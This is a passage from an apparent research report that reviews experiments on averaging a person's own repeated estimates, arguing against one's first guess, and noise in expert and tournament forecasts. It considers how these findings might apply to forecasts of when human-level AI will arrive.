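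A question about AI timelines also asks for a year, but this similarity may be misleading. A student asked when work began on the Palace of Versailles knows something about the period and can narrow the answer to a few centuries. A forecaster asked when AI will do every job has no latest possible date and no past case to recall, so the task may be closer to guessing the depth of the sea.

Rauhut and Lorenz found even larger differences between questions. Their 144 participants at ETH Zurich knew in advance that they would guess five times, and were paid for the accuracy of each guess. Across all six questions, their fitted curve implies that a second guess reduced the squared error by 11% and that five guesses reduced it by 18%. It also implies that unlimited guesses would have reduced the error by 22%, about as much as averaging the guesses of 1.28 people.

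The benefit varied widely by question. For Switzerland's population density, averaging endless guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging one guess each from 2.7 people. The equivalent was 2.2 people for the length of the border with Italy, but only 1.01 for Zurich's population growth and 1.05 for the number of murders in the country, so guessing again was nearly useless on those two questions. For the number of registered rapes it was 0.88, meaning that the average was worse than the first guess. Only 48 people answered each question, so these figures are imprecise. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that some questions were so hard that people could not come up with guesses on both sides of the truth.

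Müller-Trede points out that all six are of the type on which the Barcelona students gained nothing, and wonders whether people would gain more on subjects they know well. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) reports some evidence against this. People who had practised with feedback gave nearly the same answer each time and gained nothing from averaging.

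Probabilities may be another exception. In their 2014 review, Herzog and Hertwig knew of only one study that averaged one person's repeated confidence judgments. *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) found no benefit from doing so. There is therefore less evidence about whether averaging helps experts who state a timeline as a series of probabilities than about whether it helps those who name a year.

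### Which average to use

In the casino contests, the choice of average mattered more than the number of guesses. In 2013, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of all the guesses was 74,936, almost six times the true number, because a small share of the guesses were enormous. The geometric mean, which multiplies n guesses together and takes the nth root, was 10,168, 19% too low. It was more accurate than 90% of the individual guesses in 2013 and 84% in 2014. In 2015 it was 86% too high and more accurate than only about half of the guesses, but the arithmetic mean was more than ten times the true number.

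With only two guesses from one person, the arithmetic mean may be better than the geometric mean. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which 6,942 readers guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow twice. The true distance is 2,486 km. The typical error was 918 km for the first guess, 916 km for the arithmetic mean of the two and 940 km for the geometric mean, which was therefore worse than the first guess alone. With absurd answers removed, the arithmetic mean reduced the error from 858 to 845 km, or 1.5%. Averaging the guesses of two different readers reduced it to 714 km. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that the geometric mean protects against outliers, and two numbers can't really contain an outlier. The survey had only one question, so it can't settle which mean is better.

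The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean could affect a forecast measured in years from now. If an expert says 4 years on one occasion and 25 on another, the arithmetic mean is 14.5 years and the geometric mean is 10.

### Repeating an answer and settling on one

People often give the same answer twice unless someone asks for a different one, as Vul and Pashler did. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski asked questions about animals, such as how long a red fox lives, and let a comparison group keep or change its answers. When the screen showed people their first answers, averaging made no difference to the error on about 53% of questions, mostly because they repeated the same number. When the screen didn't show their first answers, averaging made no difference on 24%. For four out of five people in the comparison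 group, the median change in error from averaging was exactly zero.

People who have two different answers rarely average them. Müller-Trede showed 52 students their own two earlier answers to some of the questions and paid them for the accuracy of a third. Only about 10% of the students consistently chose something close to the average, and more than 30% of the final answers lay outside the range of the first two. The final answers were not significantly more accurate than the first ones, even though plain averages would have been. The gain in these experiments came from averages the researchers calculated, so an expert who rereads two old forecasts and settles on a date that feels right may gain nothing.

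### How large is the gain?

In the laboratory experiments, an immediate second guess reduced squared error by 2% to 11% compared with the first guess. When the second guess came three weeks later, the reduction was 10% in one experiment and 18% in the other. The casino figures of 14% to 21% are higher, but they include learning. For a question that someone knows a little about, a fair estimate of the reduction is 5–10% for a quick second guess and 10–20% for one made a few weeks later. For questions they know nothing about, the estimate is close to zero.

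The percentage gain looks about twice as large in squared error as it does in years. A 10% reduction in squared error reduces the typical error by 5%, and a 20% reduction reduces it by 11%. If an expert's dates were typically off by ten years, averaging two estimates of the same date would reduce that to between 8.9 and 9.5 years, provided that the gains carry over to forecasts.

These are also averages over many questions, and on any one question, averaging is only slightly more likely to help than to hurt. Among people in Gomilsek and colleagues' comparison group who could not see their first answers, the average was closer to the truth than the first guess on about 41% of questions, further away on about 35%, and just as far on the rest. Someone who averages their guesses on hundreds of questions can rely on a small improvement, but they can't rely on it for a single question such as the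 date of human-level AI.

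## Does arguing against your own first estimate help?

Compared with simply answering again, arguing against your first estimate makes your second one differ more from it, but doesn't reliably make the average of the two more accurate. In the largest recent experiments, imagining how someone who disagrees would answer helped when people's first estimates were far off and tended to hurt when they were nearly right.

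Answering the same question again and averaging the two answers improves accuracy only a little, partly because people tend to use the same knowledge both times. A second estimate that starts from different assumptions might have a different error, so averaging could cancel more of the error.

### Four steps to a contrary estimate

In their 2009 experiment, Herzog and Hertwig gave people four instructions for making a second estimate:

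1. Assume that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could be mistaken.
3. Work out what those reasons imply. Was the first estimate too high or too low?
4. Make a second estimate from this new point of view.

The last step is to average the two estimates. The method is called dialectical bootstrapping. "Dialectical" refers to the philosopher Hegel's idea that thought moves from a claim to its opposite and then to a combination of both. "Bootstrapping" refers to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own bootstraps.

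Suppose an expert first estimates that human-level AI will arrive in 2036. The expert then assumes this is wrong, notices that it depends on data centres getting all the electricity they need, decides that 2036 is probably too early and gives a second estimate of 2042. The average is 2039.

Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students at the University of Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events, ten from each of the 16th through 19th centuries. The students didn't know there would be a second round. In that round, 50 of them saw their first answers and worked through the four steps. The other 51 just answered again, without seeing their first answers.

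For each question, the researchers then calculated the percentage by which averaging two answers reduced the error of the first, and took each student's median across the 40 questions. This median gain averaged 0.3% for students who answered again and 4.1% for students who argued against themselves. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's gave a gain of 7.1%. The two answers fell on opposite sides of the true date 7.9% of the time for students who answered again, 13.6% for students who argued against themselves and 17.6% for pairs of students.

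By this measure, a student's own contrary opinion was worth a little over half as much as someone else's opinion. Of the 50 students who used the method, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

The two groups also had different incentives. Students who argued against themselves had the better of each pair of answers counted towards a prize, which encouraged bold second answers, while the others had one of the two counted at random. To check whether this explained the result, Herzog and Hertwig recruited 50 more students who simply answered again under the more generous rule. Their gain was only 0.7%.

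### Two measures, two verdicts

White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same answers and found no advantage for the four steps. Students who simply answered again repeated their first answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for students who assumed it was wrong before answering again. Repeating an answer leaves the average unchanged, so averaging gains nothing on that question.

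These zeros matter because Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median gain. If averaging helps on about as many questions as it hurts, the median falls on an unchanged answer, however large the gains are on other questions. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply answered again, but for only two of the 50 who argued against themselves.

For example, suppose a student's errors on five questions are 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 years, and averaging in a second answer changes them to 50, 80, 100, 110 and 210. Two errors grew by 10 years, one stayed the same, and the other two shrank by 20 and 50 years. The median gain is therefore zero, even though the median error fell from 120 years to 100.

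White and Antonakis found that the median error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from 130.9 to 125.8 for students who argued against themselves and from 130.5 to 125.4 for students who just answered again. It also fell by 5.1 years among the 50 extra students. Of the five measures they tried, arguing against oneself did better on the three that start from the gain on each question, but not on the two that compare median errors.

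Herzog and Hertwig had also limited the influence of outliers by excluding the 20% of students with the largest gains and the 20% with the smallest before averaging. White and Antonakis apparently kept everyone, which raised the average gains to 1.0% for answering again and 4.6% for the four steps. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so the conclusion in this experiment depended on the measure, not the trimming.

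Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended counting the unchanged answers because people hesitate to change their minds, and the instructions are meant to overcome that hesitation. They suggested that future studies use several measures and average them if none is clearly best.

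White and Antonakis suggest that people have some sense of when they can't improve on their first answer. If so, making them change it adds little, which would explain why the typical error shrank equally in both groups. An expert who wants smaller errors should probably give more weight to White and Antonakis's comparison, since it measures the size of the typical error directly. In that comparison, the four steps reduced the error no more than simply answering again did.

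### Asking whether the first guess was too high or too low

The third step tells people to consider whether their first estimate was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons tested that question separately in nine studies with 8,465 people. Participants made a guess, saw it again and then had to make a different one. Before making the second guess, some had to say whether the first was too high or too low.

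In most of the studies, people estimated what percentage of the participants had some preference or habit, such as being more interested in politics than in sports. One study used basketball results instead, and another used stock prices. In each of the first four studies, averaging was less useful when people chose a direction before guessing again. The average beat the first guess 46% to 50% of the time, compared with 47% to 55% when they simply guessed again. The drop was 2 to 6 percentage points, and it was clearly significant in two of the four studies.

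Most of the true answers were moderate, and about three-quarters of the first guesses were too far from 50%. People who simply guessed again usually moved back towards 50%, which was the right direction. People who had to choose a direction moved further from 50% more often. In the second study, 40% of their new guesses were more extreme than their first ones, compared with 29% for people who simply guessed again.

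If the question pushes people towards more extreme answers, it should help when the truth is extreme and first guesses are too cautious. Gaertig and Simmons tested this with 1,280 people. Some questions had moderate answers, between 30% and 70%, such as how many people prefer cats to dogs. Others had extreme answers, below 20% or above 80%, such as how many people have tried bungee jumping (5%) or own a television (95%). Choosing a direction reduced the share of averages that beat the first guess from 50.9% to 47.9% for the moderate questions, but raised it from 53.1% to 57.9% for the extreme ones.

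Gaertig and Simmons think that people answer an easier question than the one they are asked. Someone who guessed that 91% of people own a television and must say whether the true figure is higher may think "that's a lot of people" and answer "higher". This intuition is right when the quantity really is extreme. When it is moderate, people have no such intuition, and many may be choosing a direction at random.

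The extra question also made second guesses more similar to first guesses, which could explain the harm because similar guesses normally leave less error for averaging to cancel. To test this, Gaertig and Simmons asked a third group whether 50%, instead of their own guess, was too high or too low. This also brought the two guesses closer together but did not reduce the benefit of averaging, so the outward push is the more likely cause of the harm.

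Gaertig and Simmons advise managers to discourage people from thinking about how their first guess was wrong, unless the correct answer is probably extreme. This advice may go further than their evidence, because they tested only asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low. They did not have people list reasons first, which might have given them a basis for answering.

They also point out that the effect is hard to predict when a scale has no obvious midpoint, as with dates for human-level AI. An expert who estimates 2029 and considers that very soon might choose an even earlier date when asked whether the estimate is too early or too late, while an expert who estimates 2060 and considers that far away might choose an even later one. Their forecasts would then move further apart even though neither expert had any new evidence.

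### Answering as someone you disagree with

People can also get a different estimate by taking someone else's point of view. Herzog and Hertwig had reported gains similar to those in their history experiment when people forecast the 2007 Swiss election twice, once as themselves and once as someone unlike them. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, studied this in five experiments with 6,425 people and 53,086 estimates. After people had answered once, the researchers told them to picture a friend whose opinions were very different from their own and answer again as that friend.

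Averaging the first answer with the imagined friend's answer was more accurate than averaging it with an ordinary second guess. The advantage was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations. The friend had to be someone who disagrees. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* describes a follow-up in which answering as a friend with similar opinions worked no better than guessing again. The researchers think disagreement helps because it makes people consider numbers they would otherwise rule out.

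Arguing against your first estimate can also move you too far from it. The poster *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* reports that the method did much worse than the alternatives when the true answer was close to 0% or 100%. If the true answer is 97%, a guess can't be more than three points too high, so a very different second guess will almost always be far too low.

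Gaertig and Simmons found the opposite for a different instruction. Asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low helped when the truth was extreme. That question tends to make a guess more extreme, while answering as a disagreeing friend tends to move an extreme guess back across the scale.

Forecast dates for an AI milestone have a lower limit, because the milestone can't arrive in the past. Suppose an expert says 2029 and imagines a sceptical friend saying 2060, so the average is mid-2044. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the first estimate is one year off and the average is more than 14 years off. If it arrives in 2045, the first estimate is 16 years off and the average is almost exactly right. Including the sceptic's date therefore reduces the error if the milestone arrives late but increases it a lot if the milestone is close.

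### Many people but few questions

Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data from the five experiments and concluded that the benefit of the disagreeing friend was an illusion. It appeared because the original statistical model left out a random slope for items (the questions in the experiments).

Some questions are harder than others, so everyone makes larger errors on them whatever the instructions, and Van de Calseyde and Efendić's model allowed for this. But the instructions may also work better on some questions than on others. A random slope lets the effect of the instructions vary from question to question, and the model then uses that variation to estimate how uncertain the average effect is.

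Suppose that in an experiment with ten questions, imagining a disagreeing friend reduces the squared error by 300 on four questions and increases it by 150 on the other six, for an average improvement of 30. With hundreds of people answering every question, each effect is known quite precisely. A statistical model that assumes the same effect on every question will count the thousands of answers as separate evidence and show a small but reliable benefit.

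But the researchers want to know whether the instructions work on questions in general, and they tested only ten. If the next ten questions included three of the first kind and seven of the second, the average improvement of 30 would turn into a loss of 15. A model with a random slope accounts for this variation between questions. In this example, the standard error of the average improvement would be about 70, so an improvement of 30 could easily be due to the choice of questions. Recruiting more people would hardly reduce the standard error, but adding questions would.

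When Fiechter included the random slope, the overall benefit disappeared. Some questions still showed a benefit, mostly those where people's first guesses were far from the truth. The original experiments used six to twelve questions each. Van de Calseyde and Efendić later acknowledged that their first experiment, with 880 people and ten questions, had only a 27% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations under the stricter model. Fiechter's result shows that the original evidence was too weak to establish that the method helps, but not that the method has no effect.

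### Hard questions and easy ones

*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reported three new preregistered experiments in response. The first two used the same 120 questions with percentage answers, such as how much of the world's tea China produces, and each person answered a block of ten twice. The third used 30 of the 120 questions. After the researchers excluded people who had looked up answers, 2,884 participants remained.

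When people answered as an imagined friend who disagreed with them, their answers were again much less similar to their first guesses. In the three experiments, first guesses had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.78 with ordinary second guesses but only 0.33 with the imagined friend's answers. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 35% to 42% of the time when the second was the friend's, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary second guesses.

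The effect on accuracy was less clear. In the three experiments, averaging with an ordinary second guess reduced the mean squared error by 57, 44 and 58, and averaging with the friend's answer reduced it by 77, 73 and 108. The friend's answer helped more each time, but the difference was distinguishable from zero only in the second experiment, and only barely. The experiments also shared their questions, so their results aren't fully independent.

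The researchers then ranked the questions by difficulty, measured by the squared error of people's first guesses. The table shows how often averaging with the friend's answer was more accurate than averaging with an ordinary second guess.

| Questions | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5 of 15 |
| Moderately easy | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | – |
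| Moderately difficult | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 | – |
| Most difficult | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 15 |
| All | 63 of 120 | 66 of 120 | 18 of 30 |

The friend's answer did better on most of the hardest questions and worse on most of the easiest. Results on questions of intermediate difficulty were inconsistent. It makes sense that difficulty matters, because a wider range of second estimates helps when the first estimate is further off.

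In the first experiment, the researchers thought of analysing difficulty only after collecting the data. They planned the analysis in advance for the second, and for the third they also used the earlier results to rank the questions beforehand. The pattern appeared in all three experiments, which makes it more believable than the overall benefit in the 2022 experiments.

The finding is harder to use in practice, because people don't know how far off their estimates are. Van de Calseyde and Efendić suggest that people might use their confidence, or the time they need to answer, as a clue, but they did not test this. They found much the same pattern when they defined a question as difficult if people's first guesses varied widely, which an AI forecaster can observe. Experts' estimates of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades, so by this definition the question is very difficult.

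That is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect a contrary estimate to help with AI timelines. The participants were online volunteers from the United States and Britain answering general-knowledge questions on a scale from 0% to 100%. Errors on that scale can't exceed 100 points, but an imagined sceptic's date for human-level AI can be wrong by centuries. Van de Calseyde and Efendić also note that some volunteers may not have imagined a disagreeing friend at all and may just have typed a very different number.

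### Thinking of similar cases instead

Gomilsek and colleagues compared Herzog and Hertwig's four steps with a method that doesn't require people to reject their first answer. In the experiment about animals, some of the 285 participants used the four steps to make their second estimates. Others thought of two similar animals they knew well, estimated the same quantity for each, and used the results to revise their first answer. The researchers called the second method a Fermian strategy, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for getting rough answers by breaking problems into parts.

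Half of the people in each of these two groups, and half of those in the comparison group that used no special method, saw their first answers. This corrected a weakness in Herzog and Hertwig's design, in which only the students who argued against themselves saw theirs. Seeing the first answers made no significant difference to the gains.

The next table divides people by their median gain across the questions.

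| Method for the second estimate | More accurate | No change | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing against the first estimate | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Thinking of similar cases | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| No special method | 15% | 81% | 4% |

Arguing against the first estimate helped the most people, but it also hurt by far the most. Across all participants, the gain from thinking of similar cases averaged 2.6% for people who saw their first answers and 3.9% for people who did not. Arguing against the first estimate did no better than using no special method. The second estimates on their own became slightly more accurate when people thought of similar cases and slightly less accurate when they argued against themselves.

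Trimming reversed this ranking. When the researchers left out the 20% of people with the largest gains and the 20% with the smallest, as Herzog and Hertwig had done, the gains from arguing against the first estimate were 1.6% and 1.4%, and those from thinking of similar cases fell to 0.3% and 1.0%. Among people who argued against themselves, trimming removed similar numbers of people whose accuracy had improved and worsened, so the average changed little. Among people who thought of similar cases, trimming the largest gains removed mostly people who had improved, while trimming the smallest removed the few who had worsened and many whose accuracy had not changed.

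Neither version shows a statistically significant difference between the two methods. The average that includes everyone is the better guide for choosing between them, because there is no reason to exclude the people who benefited most unless their gains came from typing errors or absurd first answers. That average does not support arguing against yourself.

Asking someone else was better than any of these methods. When people argued against their first estimate and then made a second, the average of the two was closer to the truth than the average of their first estimate and a stranger's about 43% of the time. Using the stranger's estimate was better about 50% of the time, and the rest were ties. AI forecasters rarely need to imagine someone who disagrees with them, because many of their colleagues have published very different dates.

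Contrary thinking also failed to make people less overconfident. For each estimate, Gomilsek and colleagues asked for a range that would contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges around the first estimates contained it only 30% to 34% of the time, and the ranges people gave after arguing against themselves contained it slightly less often. So an expert whose 10th and 90th percentiles for an AI milestone are too close together shouldn't expect the four steps to widen the gap.

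### Moving errors between questions

Contrary instructions may add little knowledge overall if they help on some questions and hurt on others. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* (2026), a reanalysis of several earlier experiments, supports this. For each question, it compares the squared error of a crowd's first estimates with that of the same crowd's second estimates, before averaging the two.

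After people argued against their first estimates, their second estimates were less accurate on average. When they just answered again, the error hardly changed. When they imagined a friend who disagreed, their answers moved more and became more spread out, but errors shrank on some questions and grew on others, with no improvement on average. Imagining how people in general would answer helped on one set of 20 questions but not on a related set of eight, so the effect of even this milder instruction depended heavily on the questions chosen.

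These results cover only the second estimates, so averaging them with the first estimates could still improve accuracy. But any such gain comes only from errors canceling out. The instructions don't seem to help people remember or notice much that makes the second estimate more accurate on its own.

### What people do with two estimates of their own

All of these gains depend on people averaging their estimates. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, examined what people do when they are free to choose. They asked 285 students in Basel 20 questions with percentage answers. One group answered twice without special instructions. A second group argued against their first estimate before making another. The third group did the same, but also thought of reasons they might be wrong before entering their first estimate. Then all the students saw their two answers to each question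 and gave a third answer.

Arguing against their first estimate encouraged students to settle on a number between their two answers. Among those who had argued against themselves, 62% mostly did this, compared with 41% of those who had simply answered again. Only 15% and 20%, respectively, mostly chose one of their earlier answers. Students also gave the two answers more equal weight when they were further apart, as if to protect themselves against a large mistake.

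But few students gave their first two answers roughly equal weight most of the time, and about one in eight usually gave a final answer outside the range of those two. The table shows each group's mean error in percentage points, and the error it would have had with a plain average.

| Group | First estimate | Second estimate | Plain average | Student's own final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered again | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
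| Argued against the first estimate | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Argued before both estimates | 17.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 17.2 |

The students' own final answers were slightly less accurate than a plain average in all three groups. When students did not combine their two answers, only 42% of them did better than they would have by averaging. For students who had argued against themselves, averaging was typically more accurate than using only the better of their two sets of answers, even if they had known which set that was.

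The differences between the columns are small, though, and the largest improvement in the table came before any averaging. Students who looked for reasons they might be wrong before entering their first estimate were about 1.6 points more accurate on that estimate. Averaging in a second estimate reduced their error by only another 0.3 points. An expert could also look for such reasons before naming a date for human-level AI. But someone who has spent years defending a forecast has probably heard most of the objections already, and may gain less from listing them than a student answering a question for the first time.

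## Do the gains hold for experts and for long-range questions?

Nobody appears to have measured whether averaging your own forecasts helps with long-range questions, and the evidence on experts is mixed. People who practise a task with quick feedback become so consistent that averaging their own answers adds little or nothing. But professionals in many fields contradict themselves when they judge the same case twice, so averaging could reduce the noise in their judgments. When people forecast real events, averaging two guesses helped slightly with basketball games and not at all with share prices.

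Most of the experiments so far tested non-experts on general-knowledge questions. An AI timeline usually comes from a specialist and concerns an event that may be decades away. Either difference could change the result.

### What twelve practice trials did

Fiechter and Kornell tested the effect of expertise by training some participants. In their first experiment, they showed 63 people a box of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds at a time and asked how many there were. Each person made 60 estimates, ten for each of six numbers, and the asterisks were rearranged every time so that people could not recognise a repeated number. The researchers measured errors as a fraction of the true number, so an answer of 45 or 55 for 50 asterisks was an error of 0.1. In the second experiment, 62 new people first did 12 practice trials and saw the correct number after each one.

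The researchers then fitted the curve b + a/t to averages of one person's estimates and to averages of different people's estimates. The value of b for the averages across different people is the shared bias, and the difference between the two values of b is the personal bias.

| Part of the squared error | No practice | After 12 practice trials |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| Personal bias | 0.045 | 0.018 |
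| Noise | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Total for one estimate | 0.140 | 0.026 |

Practice cut total squared error to about a fifth, shrinking the typical miss from 37% of the true number to 16%. It removed around 90% of both the shared bias and the noise but only 60% of the personal bias, which made up most of the remaining error. Averaging endless guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging one guess each from 2.1 people before practice, and from 1.3 people after it. Averaging guesses from ten different people still reduced the practised group's squared error by about 80%.

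Fiechter and Kornell concluded that experts give almost the same answer every time and should consult other experts instead of themselves, but their evidence for "no gain at all" is weaker than it looks. The table implies that a second guess would still have reduced the practised group's error by about 10%. That figure is probably too high, because the model did not allow negative noise, which pushes estimates near zero slightly upward. The researchers' statistical test, however, was biased towards zero. It compared zero noise with an alternative in which noise could easily be 0.5, about twenty times the total error that remained after practice. Against that alternative, a small amount of noise is hard to distinguish from none, and the test favoured zero by 50 to 1. A rough recalculation with an alternative of 0.02, closer to the errors people actually made, favours zero by only about 2 to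 1. The safest reading is that practice left a gain too small to matter much.

### Are AI forecasters like the practised group?

Twelve rounds of counting stars do not make someone an expert in the usual sense, and Fiechter and Kornell say more work is needed on people who do such tasks in daily life. But their second group did get feedback: they saw the right answer seconds after each guess, on the same task and scale.

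People who forecast when AI will reach human level have never had such feedback, because there are no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to practise on. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that to judge how good an expert's intuition is likely to be, we need to know how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the expert had to learn. AI forecasters may know a lot about the technology, but they have had little opportunity to learn to predict when it will arrive. If feedback is what removed the noise in the star experiment, their forecasts may still be as noisy as a novice's, and averaging could help them more than it helped the practised group.

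The opposite argument is that people can become consistent without becoming accurate. An expert who has publicly defended a date and built a spreadsheet around it may give almost the same forecast every time. Averaging those forecasts would cancel very little noise and leave the expert's bias unchanged.

A spreadsheet doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to choose its inputs. Kokotajlo's revision described earlier came partly from changing one input after a new model impressed him. A forecaster who fills in the inputs afresh, without looking at the old ones, might therefore get quite different answers each time, while one who only updates the old file will not. Finding out which is more common would require data on how much experts' answers change when nothing else has.

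### Professionals who disagree with themselves

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* lists studies in medicine, clinical psychology, neuropsychology, forensics, finance and management, agriculture and weather forecasting, all of which found that experts changed their judgments of the same case. For example, a doctor may classify a mass on a breast scan as cancerous, then look at the same image later and call it benign. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, yet they still sometimes judge the same case differently, so real feedback doesn't necessarily remove noise as thoroughly as practice did in the star experiment.

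Individual experts can differ widely in how consistent their own judgments are. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, three experts sorted the same 69 lesions into five categories on two occasions. One expert gave the same answer both times for 94% of the lesions, another for 83% and the third for only 64%. With just two categories, definite blood vessel invasion and everything else, the figures rose to 99%, 93% and 83%.

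The experts still agreed with themselves much more than with one another. In the first round, agreement between them was 38% with five categories and 70% with two. Van Dolder and van den Assem found the same pattern among casino players, whose personal biases varied more than their noise. Averaging or combining repeated readings might be worthwhile for the least consistent expert. The most consistent one would gain almost nothing, and the average of the three would be a poor guide to either.

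It is unclear where AI forecasters fall in this range, and even the general evidence is thin. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on whether professionals give the same judgment when they assess the same case again, most of it from medicine and psychology, meteorology, personnel management and business. The studies varied greatly in method and quality, and average consistency differed between fields. Ashton called knowledge of this basic property of human judgment "quite meager".

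Even if AI timeline forecasters are as inconsistent as the third thyroid expert, it would be harder to get two independent judgments from them. Pathologists can look at the same slide again, but a forecaster remembers the last answer and sees slightly different evidence each month.

### Games and share prices

Many of the earlier experiments asked about settled facts. Gaertig and Simmons included two studies that asked about future events. As in their other experiments, some people had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again.

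In the basketball study, 610 people predicted the winner and winning margin of eight American professional games, one or two days ahead. When people simply guessed again, the average of their two predictions was better than the first in 54.8% of cases. When they had to choose a direction first, it was better in 50.4%. People who simply guessed again mostly moved towards a closer game. Only 30% of their second guesses predicted a bigger win for the same team, compared with 44% among people who had to choose a direction.

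The researchers scored these predictions against the betting market's expected margin instead of the final results, because a single game depends heavily on luck and the market's forecast is known to be good. The study therefore shows that averaging brought people closer to the view of a large, well-informed crowd. AI timelines have no market with a comparable record to score against.

Another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with the 54.8%. When a person's two basketball guesses differed in accuracy, the second was better 62% of the time. Whenever the second guess is closer to the target than the first, the average of the two is also closer than the first, so the average should have beaten the first guess at least 62% of the time. Perhaps the two figures use different targets. Either way, the size of the basketball gain is uncertain.

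In the stock study, 1,191 people predicted the prices of ten well-known companies two weeks ahead, and this time the researchers scored the guesses against the actual prices. The average of the two guesses beat the first guess in 49.1% of cases when people guessed again and 47.3% when they chose a direction first, so averaging did not help in either group.

Among people who simply guessed again, 54.2% of second guesses moved in the right direction, but many moved too far. Two guesses for the same share differed by 2.3% of its price on average. If the first guess was only 0.5% too high, a second guess 2.3% lower would make the average about 0.65% too low, which is slightly worse. Averaging can help only a little when the first guess is already close and the remaining error is due to luck.

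Gaertig and Simmons warn against reading much into the stock result, because short-term price changes are largely random. They designed the study to see how the extra question changes people's second guesses, and treated accuracy as a secondary measure. Their participants were online volunteers, not analysts. The two studies suggest that a small gain can carry over to future events but often won't. Neither study tested forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

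### Noise in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide a much larger set of judgments about future events. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a contest in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become an EU candidate by the end of 2011. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used these forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise* to estimate why people's Brier scores differed.

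Satopää and colleagues explain their three components, information, bias and noise, with a coin. Suppose you have to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. With no other knowledge, you should say 25%. If someone tells you that the first toss was heads, you should say 50%, and if it was tails, 0%. They call this information, because your answer varies with the outcome. If you wrongly believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, you will say 36%, which is bias. If someone tells you about a toss of an unrelated coin and you mistake it for the first toss, your answer will also move between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

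To estimate these components for real events, the researchers assumed that each event depends on a hidden total of all the signals for and against it. Forecasters see some of the relevant signals, which gives them information, and pick up irrelevant ones, which add noise. With forecasts on many questions, the researchers can use the model to separate information from noise. The table compares forecasts on 140 questions, made 30 days before the answers were known, by untrained individuals and by superforecasters (the top 2% of each year's forecasters, who worked in teams).

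| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Cut in the untrained group's Brier score if this component were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is best) | 0.36 | −0.09 | 25% |
| Information (1 is best) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Noise (0 is best) | 1.02 | 0.28 | 55% |

The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the untrained individuals, and lower noise explained about half of the difference that the model attributed to the three components. Noise was also the largest source of error in the other comparison groups, and removing it would have roughly halved their Brier scores. Even a short course meant to correct biases improved individual forecasters almost entirely by reducing their noise.

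This is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because Satopää and colleagues define noise more broadly than the experiments on repeated guesses do. They estimated one noise level for each group and counted as noise any variation between forecasts that was unrelated to the outcome. If one member habitually gives probabilities that are too high and another gives ones that are too low, both habits add to the group's noise, even though each person would do the same thing next time. This report calls such habits personal bias. The researchers also count overconfidence as noise, and an overconfident person may well be overconfident every time.

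The model therefore can't show how much a forecaster would gain by answering twice. The researchers never compared two answers from one person to the same question, and they say that estimating the components for each person would require new statistical methods. Their figure of about half is best read as an upper limit, because an unknown part of it is noise that changes from one asking to the next, and averaging two answers would remove at most half of that part's variance.

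*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues on methods of combining forecasts, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But the same difficulty applies, because the averaged forecasts came from different people. Averaging across people also cancels personal habits that would remain if one person averaged their own forecasts.

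The researchers also used only questions open for 180 days or less, and only forecasts made no more than 60 days before the answer. They found that training teams reduced noise more at 30 to 60 days than closer to the event. Concluding that noise matters even more for forecasts several years ahead would stretch a trend measured over two months across a period dozens of times as long.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

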